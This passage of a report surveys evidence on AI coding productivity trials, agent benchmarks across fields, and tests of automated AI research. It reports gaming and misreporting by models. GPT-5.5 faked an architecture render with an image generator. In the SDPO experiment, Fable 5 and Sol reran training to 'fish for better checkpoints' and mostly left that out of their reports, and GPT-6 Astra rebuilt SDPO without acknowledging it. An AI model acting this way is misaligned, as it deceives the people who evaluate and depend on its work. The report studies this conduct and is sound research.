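METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, using newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. For the returning developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, it estimated that AI cut them by 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

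METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

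A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer withholds a fifth of their work, and AI would halve the time for that work and save 5% on the rest. The trial would record a saving of 5%, but the saving across all the work would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%.

This bias makes AI look less useful only if developers can tell which tasks it will speed up. They badly overestimated its benefits in the first trial, but there is some evidence that they can tell where it will help more. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

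Agents also made task times hard to record. If a developer runs two agents for two hours and finishes two tasks, each task may appear to have taken two hours, although the developer spent only one hour per task. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster.

METR is redesigning the study, and each option it has described has a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but they would be more expensive. Setting everyone the same tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks from the study, but the trial would be less realistic than the original. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would reduce the selection of which tasks enter the study, but even more developers might refuse to take part, and a trial of the same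 size would be worse at detecting an effect.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Records of people's work with agents offer a cheaper approach, because nobody has to give up AI. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR then calculated

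time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

It measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. The factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5. Trials in which people do one task at a time could miss this kind of gain.

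METR treats these speedup factors as a loose upper limit on the real gain in productivity. Its model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of people's own but tended to be too high, and METR had only 34 human estimates for comparison. The staff's own estimates of their speedup were all below the calculated factors.

A larger problem is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. If an agent builds a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, the time savings factor is 10. But if the chart was worth only two hours of the person's time, they would not have made it without AI, and the gain in value is at most twofold. In a sample of eight changes to METR's software, such extra work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Epoch AI treats its own estimates of this type as an upper limit for the same reason.

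### Other trials

Earlier trials mostly found that AI made developers faster, but they tested simpler tools and often simpler work. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), developers wrote a web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, finished 55.8% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that the task was very basic, developers could see the tests it had to pass, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

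In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the more realistic task of adding a logging service to existing code that they didn't know. Those with AI took an average of 96 minutes, and those without took 114. After controlling for seniority and other differences between the engineers, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase.

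The largest completed trials took place at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined data on 4,867 developers from these trials. The companies had randomly chosen some of them to be offered Copilot early. Many ignored the offer, and at Microsoft only 8.5% had signed up after two weeks. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on developers who used Copilot because they were offered it. If an offer raises a group's output by 10% but gets only 40% of its members to use the tool, the effect on those users is 10%/0.4, or 25%.

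By this method, Copilot increased the number of completed pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) by 26%. The standard error was 10 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, which fits METR's finding that AI was least helpful to people doing familiar work. Microsoft's trial ended early because developers in the comparison group wanted Copilot. METR later faced the same problem in its second trial.

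| Trial | Sample | Tool | Task | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 developers | GitHub Copilot | Write a simple web server | 55.8% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | Their normal work | 26% more pull requests |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | Google's code completion and editing tools, 2024 | Add a logging service | 21% less time |
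| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced developers | Mainly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Tasks from their own projects | 19% more time |
| METR, second trial | 10 returning developers | Newer tools, including agents, from August 2025 | Tasks from their own projects | 18% less time |
| METR, second trial | 47 new developers | Newer tools, including agents, from August 2025 | Tasks from their own projects | 4% less time |

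The table doesn't show a simple trend over time, because the trials differ in participants, tasks and measures as well as tools. Measures vary across the whole field. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, although a typical study used only five.

Few trials compare agents with older assistants. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes one in which 20 experienced Copilot users did tasks with both Copilot and the agent OpenHands, in random order. According to *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), the agent reduced the effort needed and completed some tasks that the users might not have managed alone, but they had trouble understanding what it had done. None of the trials in the table measured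 how well people could work without AI afterwards. Fan (2026) notes in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that experiments on learning give very different results depending on how people use the AI.

### From faster tasks to a faster job

Even a large saving on coding tasks speeds up a whole job much less, because developers also attend meetings, review other people's work and decide what to build. Suppose coding takes 40% of a developer's time and AI makes it five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the same mix of work then goes

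1/(0.6 + 0.4/5) = 1/0.68 = 1.47 times as fast

If coding took no time at all, the figure would still be only 1/0.6, or 1.67.

But a developer who can code five times as fast will probably do more of it. If they still spend 40% of the day coding, they produce five times as much code and the same amount of everything else. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 = 2.6 days. Estimates based on transcripts produce this kind of figure, which overstates the benefit if the extra code is worth less than the code the developer would have written anyway.

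Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, distinguish the gain on old tasks, the gain in value and the gain on new tasks. Here the gain on old tasks is 1.47, the gain on new tasks is 2.6, and the gain in value lies somewhere between them. Under one common economic assumption, value is proportional to c^0.4 × w^0.6, where c is the amount of coding and w the amount of other work. A fivefold increase in coding then raises value by a factor of 5^0.4, or about 1.9.

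The choice of assumption also affects estimates for a whole economy. METR (2026) examined an estimate that people regularly use Claude for 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time those tasks take by 80%. From these figures, the common assumption gives an output gain of about 17%, which METR thinks is probably too high. Assuming instead that people keep their old mix of tasks gives about 10%.

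Data on finished software suggest that the work beyond writing code holds developers back. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, before and after they adopted AI tools. With all generations of tools up to autonomous agents, developers recorded 180% more code changes but released only 30% more software. The researchers matched these developers with similar ones from a year earlier, but the developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a trial. It also covers only public projects.

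### What the trials imply for benchmark gains

The slowdown in METR's 2025 trial is compatible with METR's time-horizon chart, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. The chart measures task length by newcomers' times, and METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, a task that took one of the trial's developers two hours might take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, far beyond the model's horizon. The trial does conflict with the common reading that a model with a one-hour horizon can take over an hour of an expert's work.

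The second trial allows a rough comparison over time. While it was running, the longest time horizons on METR's chart were about two to five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimated effect of AI went from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less for the developers who returned for the second, which is a 1.45-fold improvement in speed (1.19/0.82). The first figure includes developers who didn't return, and the bias in the second trial could mean the real gain was larger. Still, this is some evidence that people's speed improves much more slowly than time horizons do. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explained that it treats benchmark results as rough upper limits on what agents can do in practice, because agents rarely do as well in real work.

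However, whether a tool speeds up or slows down programmers is weak evidence of its autonomy. Copilot increased programmers' output in 2022 and 2023 even though it only suggested code as they typed. METR's manual review found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote working code but neglected tests and documentation. An agent like that can do much of a task unaided and still slow down an expert who has to finish it.

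The results also go out of date quickly. Most of the work in METR's first trial took place in February and March 2025. If the best models' time horizons double every four months, they grow about 30-fold in 20 months, so by late 2026 the trial was a poor guide to current tools.

A much larger trial in August 2026 used newer models. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Stanford University randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian technology company to work with no AI, a weaker set of models or a stronger one. Everyone had the same 14 programming tasks, half with precise instructions and half with the transcript of an interview in which a non-technical colleague explained what they needed. The models also attempted every task without a person, so the researchers could measure what people add and whether unclear instructions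 reduce the benefit of AI.

The design is a limited test of autonomy because both versions of the instructions contain everything needed to pass, and a program grades the code. The researchers also removed tasks that the strongest model had solved on its first try, which probably makes AI look less useful than it would be on typical tasks.

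## Whether software gains carry over to other work

The trials of coding assistance, like most of METR's tasks, involve software, but the strong claim about autonomy covers most kinds of work. Skill at software could carry over in several senses. An agent that can do a day's programming might also be able to do a day's bookkeeping. It might be far behind at bookkeeping but improving as fast as it is at programming. Or what it learned from programming might make it better at bookkeeping without any bookkeeping practice.

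The two camps often mean different things when they argue about whether gains carry over. Marcus's question of whether an agent with a 16-hour horizon in programming can follow a two-hour film is about its level of skill, while METR's evidence from other fields is mostly about growth rates. A low level in one field doesn't refute the claim about growth. Equal growth across fields doesn't show that skill has spread from one to another either, since developers may be training their models in many fields at once. Anyone who uses software scores to predict how agents will do in a field that developers have ignored is assuming that agents can improve in a field without being trained in it.

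### Time horizons in other fields

The main evidence on growth is METR's July 2025 study of nine benchmarks. It found that time horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but grew at a similar rate. If the rates are equal, computer use trails the other work by a fixed amount of time. A fiftyfold gap is about 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months if horizons double every four months.

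When fields grow at different rates, the gap between them keeps widening. Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months per doubling. At that rate, it would double three times in five years, while a field with a four-month doubling time would double 15 times.

For this study, METR combined published scores with estimates of how long the tasks take people, and ran almost no new experiments. Some of the estimates were rough. For practice versions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, Thomas Kwa estimated how contestants should divide three hours among 15 questions. For OSWorld, a test of simple tasks on a desktop computer, METR divided the length of human demonstrations by 0.72, because people had succeeded at only 72% of the tasks.

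For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR used the slope of the curve relating success to task length from its own tasks. When it tested this shortcut on its own data, the time horizons were usually within 25% of those from the full method. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, the shortcut overstated how fast horizons grew because success there depends more on task length than it does on METR's tasks.

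A time horizon means very little for some work, such as answering questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes, so METR left video out of its main comparison. The result partly addresses Marcus's film example, although answering set questions about a video differs from discussing its plot.

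METR also noted that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Operating a computer

Scores on OSWorld have risen considerably since then. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best system scored 42.5%, while people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task. In June 2026, R&D World listed Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% in November 2026 on part of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

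METR's curve gives a rough idea of what the earlier rise means for the time horizon. Suppose every task takes a person 112 seconds, and the slope b is 0.87, which is what METR assumed in its study. The horizon h for a score p is then

h = 112 seconds/(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

A score of 42.5% gives a horizon of 79 seconds, and 85% gives about 14 minutes. That is 3.4 doublings in roughly a year, or one every three and a half months, which is close to the recent pace in software. On these figures, computer use kept improving but remained behind software. The figures are only an illustration, because real tasks vary in length and the two scores come from different versions of the test.

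### Why people still write their own emails

In *Where's my ten-minute AGI?*, Epoch AI asked why agents had not taken over much ordinary office work by 2025 if they could do most tasks that take a person an hour. Its main example was email. One reason was that time horizons differ enormously between fields. On a similar chart for chess, the programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, but this would not have shown whether they could do other work. Unlike those programs, which could only play chess, one language model can attempt work in almost any field.

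Reliability was another reason, since an assistant that gets half of its emails wrong is little help. Epoch AI also argued that everyday tasks are hard to separate from the rest of a person's work. An AI answering an email about a job needs to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. An AI following up on a conversation about a project needs to know what people said, which might require recording meetings and dealing with the resulting privacy problems.

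An agent may be able to write a good reply to a meeting request but lack access to the calendar it needs, so slow automation of office work is weak evidence that skills from software have failed to carry over. But working autonomously includes finding missing information, as a new employee does by asking a colleague about a project's background. Benchmark tasks usually supply this information in advance, so they usually don't test whether an agent can find it.

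### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers have already completed, mostly for paying clients. The projects came mainly from professionals on the online marketplace Upwork and cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

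The agent receives the client's written brief and any accompanying files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the proportion of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. The rate was 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. Of the work the agents submitted, 46% was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and code for interactive charts.

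The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their standards were consistent. Two judges who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex.

By July 2026, the best rate had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Center, which developed the index with the company Scale AI, had also improved the setup by giving agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the money ran out. The published results don't separate the effect of these changes from that of better models.

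In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, equivalent to about 99 of the 240 projects. The other models in its comparison were Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9%.

These results depend on human judges. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on earlier models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it was supposed to produce from its own 3D model. A judge would have to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this.

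The Center also found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. In July, agents still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. This is a problem for the idea that agents could reach the same level in every field, because no time horizon can describe an agent's level if human time doesn't predict which projects it fails.

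Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness. However, they consider its tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

### Office work and a simulated business

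The best models also get middling scores on other tests of office work. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Anthropic reports scores of 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports results on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. Even the newer models that Hong tested in November fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

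An AI agent can meet most of the criteria for a set of tasks and still leave most of the tasks unfinished. According to Agentpedia, Claude Fable 5 met 92% of the criteria on average on the company Harvey's test of legal work, but it met all of them on only 17% of tasks.

Better programming did not bring better results on Vending-Bench, which has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, compared with 69.2% for the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to R&D World's table. On Vending-Bench, however, Fable 5's best final balance was $5,680 and Opus 4.8's was $5,787, according to Agentpedia.

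### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing whether an agent can learn something new. The agent plays small turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal, and has to work out both by trying things. Its score depends on how much it completes and how few actions it needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public tried the games to set the human standard, and that people can solve all of them.

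When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%, although agents could already do software tasks that take a person many hours. Scores then rose quickly. The middle rows of this table come from *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and ARC Prize. The Claude Fable 5.2 result comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and the GPT-6.2 Astra result comes from ARC Prize figures he quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

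| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best models at launch | Under 1% | Not given |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not given |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not given |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Not given |

The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had objected to the standard setup because it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for every company keeps the comparison fair. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score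 to the software around it.

The adapted score deserves weight, because the adapted setup gives GPT-6 Astra no hints about the games and lets it remember its own thinking, as a human player would. This score is a better guide to what the model can do than the standard score, though the standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

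Programming skill may have helped with the games. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact, code-like notation it invented for them. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote programs to search for solutions, including one for a maze. The winning entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) used a small open model that played by writing Python, treating each game as a coding problem.

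That approach suits these games because their rules are fixed. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but not AGI, because the games have predictable mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Some of the games are public, so developers could also have trained their models on similar ones, and no one can tell from the scores whether they did.

### Controlling robots

Language models have also begun to control robots, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. On RoboDojo Sim, another simulated test, Anthropic measured scores of 27.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2. Neither result shows how well the models would control a physical robot.

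### General skill or separate training

Training on code may have produced these gains by teaching habits that are useful in other kinds of work, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking the result. Or developers may have trained their models for each kind of work separately. These explanations resemble, respectively, Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" explanations of the general factor in benchmark scores.

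Anthropic's results for two successive models show how broad the gains are. Percentage points are poor for comparing tests with different starting scores, so the last column uses odds, the number of passes divided by the number of failures. The odds are calculated from Anthropic's scores, and for AA-Briefcase they count grading criteria rather than whole tasks.

| Test | Type of work | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Increase in odds |
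|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Software | 32.4% | 49.1% | 2.0 times |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Software | 56.3% | 69.9% | 1.8 times |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Using a computer | 83.5% | 89.3% | 1.6 times |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office work | 61.5% | 66.1% | 1.2 times |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% | 2.3 times |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2 times |
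| RoboDojo Sim | Robot control | 27.6% | 64.9% | 4.9 times |

Several gains outside software were at least as large as those in software, so agents aren't improving only at programming, but both explanations predict this. The Remote Labor Index is somewhat better evidence of general skill because 230 of its 240 projects are private. Developers can't practise on those projects, though they can still practise on similar work.

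Comparisons between companies' models suggest that skill in other fields comes mostly from separate training. If most of it came from training on code, the best model at coding should usually lead in those fields too. Of the five models in Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra came second on FrontierSWE but last on AA-Briefcase. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall even though it was weak at software engineering.

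The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 are also evidence that software gains don't automatically carry over to other work. Strong programming models could hardly play the games, although the test setup hid some of their ability. The later scores are harder to interpret because developers had months to prepare.

Coding could also improve other work in a more limited way, as a tool. An agent that can program can draw a floor plan, edit audio or animate a logo by writing a script, without the skills a human designer would use. Agents would then improve quickly at any work that ends in a digital file, but much less at work that depends on reacting to people or events as they happen. Researchers could test this by removing the agent's ability to run code and measuring how much of the gain remains. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 without a code interpreter, which suggests that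 much of the gain would remain.

The most direct way for a developer to test whether software gains carry over would be to give one of two copies of a model extra training on code, then compare both on office work, unfamiliar games and robot control. If the copy with extra training did better on all of them, the gains would have carried over. Outsiders can't do this with the leading models, but they can follow Epoch AI's suggestion of testing unusual skills, using private tests that they give to each new model on release. Steady improvement on such tests would be strong evidence of general skill. If scores rose only after a company began selling products for the field being tested, separate training would be the better explanation.

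## What machine-learning benchmarks say about automating AI research

If skill at software carries over to other work, AI research should be among the first fields to benefit, because so much of it is programming. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*. They expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, but most thought that agents able to solve the engineering benchmarks of the time would speed up AI research significantly. Agents have since become very good at that kind of engineering. Tests of the harder parts of research are newer and smaller, and agents do much worse on them.

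### Three benchmarks of research engineering

MLE-bench, from OpenAI, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given dataset. Engineers picked them by hand from 586 candidates, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025). The agent receives the competition's description and data, and has 24 hours to train a model and submit its predictions. A program scores the predictions and checks whether the score would have earned a bronze, silver or gold medal on the human leaderboard.

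The comparison with people is approximate. Kaggle competitions usually last weeks or months, and MLE-bench makes its own split of the data into training and test sets, so agents and people may be tested on different cases. *FML-bench* (2025) also criticises MLE-bench for emphasising data handling and submission formatting, which may draw attention away from understanding machine learning. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), the same model sometimes performed very differently in different scaffolds, whereas METR found that scaffolds made little difference on its own software tasks.

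*Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) describes RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven problems in which an agent must reduce either a model's loss (a measure of its errors) or a program's running time. METR puts all results on one scale, where 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of a strong reference solution. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to whole research projects. Agents had to reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, writing all the code themselves and running the experiments. The papers' authors helped divide this work into a total of 8,316 small requirements. Agents get partial credit, so they can score points for correct code without reproducing a paper's main finding.

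| Benchmark | Released | Best agent's result at launch | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | October 2024 | Bronze medal or better in 16.9% of competitions | Kaggle leaderboards |
| RE-Bench | November 2024 | Ahead of experts with 2 hours per problem, behind with 8 | Experts given 8 hours |
| PaperBench | April 2025 | 21.0% | Machine-learning PhDs did better on a subset |

The launch results are a poor guide to current agents. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make some training code run faster, a task that resembles one of the RE-Bench problems. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025 and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. By August 2026, Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026).

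### Whether people still gain more from extra time

In RE-Bench's best-known result, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024), who built the benchmark, found that the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per problem. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and they scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours split across several attempts, of which only the best counted. Agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they soon stopped finding improvements. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) notes that simple agents on PaperBench likewise gained little after the first hour.

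Experts probably no longer outperform agents on RE-Bench at eight hours. METR counts a RE-Bench run as a pass if the agent reaches the average score of people given eight hours. Under METR's formula with a slope of 1, an agent with a 12-hour time horizon, such as Claude Opus 4.6, should pass eight-hour tasks 60% of the time, and later models have longer horizons. This prediction is based on METR's whole task collection, so agents may do better or worse on the RE-Bench problems.

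The 32-hour result looks out of date for this kind of work too. AISI found that newer models keep improving with budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Agents have also beaten a human baseline in the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a survey of such tests by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). In all these cases, the agent could measure whether each change helped.

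### What the benchmarks leave out

Someone has to choose a problem and find a way to score the answer before building any of these benchmarks. Epoch AI tried to list everything that research at a leading AI company involves and arrived at more than sixty tasks in six categories. The three benchmarks cover only part of that list.

An agent on MLE-bench can train a small model many times in a day and learn from each result. A company's largest training runs can take months on hardware that other projects also need, so its researchers must choose which few to run. They often have to base this choice on small experiments, even though a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Afterwards they have to judge whether an improvement is real and whether it matters. An agent on a benchmark does not have to make that judgment, because a better score counts as success.

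Some developers have tried to test the whole research process by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, one of three papers by the AI system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, partly because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

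### Inventing a training method

In Epoch AI's October 2026 test, Owen and Bye set the goal and left everything else to the agent. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

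On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that broke the rules, its share fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method has no effect. The agents knew this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only briefly in its report, and Sol left its own out.

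Owen and Bye also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build it too, but gave up after several disappointing experiments, when an experienced researcher might first have suspected a fault in the implementation. Neither model matched the original result, so a shortage of ideas can't be the only obstacle. This evidence comes from a single method, however, and Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

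### Answering an open question

In the shadow evaluations by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, the agent had to decide even how to measure success. The researchers who wrote two unpublished papers rejected the agents' attempts to answer the same research questions, although the agents had done all the engineering without help. The full paper by Kirgis and colleagues lists each reviewer's marks.

| Criterion | Paper on chatbot personality | Paper on faults in a neural network |
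|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both papers had worse problems than a lack of originality. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but soon dropped them and finished with hours to spare. In dozens of rounds of revision, their AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents failed to act on this criticism. They also ignored plain instructions, including a limit on the length of the paper.

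This looks like the earlier RE-Bench pattern, in which people made better use of a long time budget than agents did. An agent speeding up code can see that more progress is possible. But in the shadow evaluations, the agents had to judge for themselves whether more work was worthwhile, and they stopped early.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the runs using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. This partly answers the objection that a better scaffold would have fixed the problem. The sample is still only two questions, and newer models have since come out.

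### Judging which research is worth doing

Researchers call the ability to choose good problems and methods "research taste". *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested it by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

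With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 5 points, so even the original 60% might have been luck. The rerun shows no sign of improvement during months when scores on engineering tests rose quickly, though it doesn't establish that newer models have worse taste. Expert opinion is also an imperfect standard, since people would agree with the labels only about three quarters of the time.

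*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later research as the standard instead. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals covered many of the same tasks and general methods as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success. They gave their lowest ratings to the proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that most of the unusual ideas were worse. Matching what people did is still a questionable goal, because a proposal that nobody else thought of could be a breakthrough.

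*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) is a smaller test of how models choose the next step in a project already under way. It uses 80 choices between possible next steps, built from 19 recent machine-learning papers. When models chose a different direction from the human researchers, they repeatedly favoured scaling up a result or showing that it applied more widely. That is often sensible, but an agent with this habit might keep extending a result of little value.

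METR's November 2026 update included a more practical test of judgement, in which models designed new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. A good evaluation has to measure something important, be possible to pass, and be hard to cheat on. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short.

### When agents can search instead of judge

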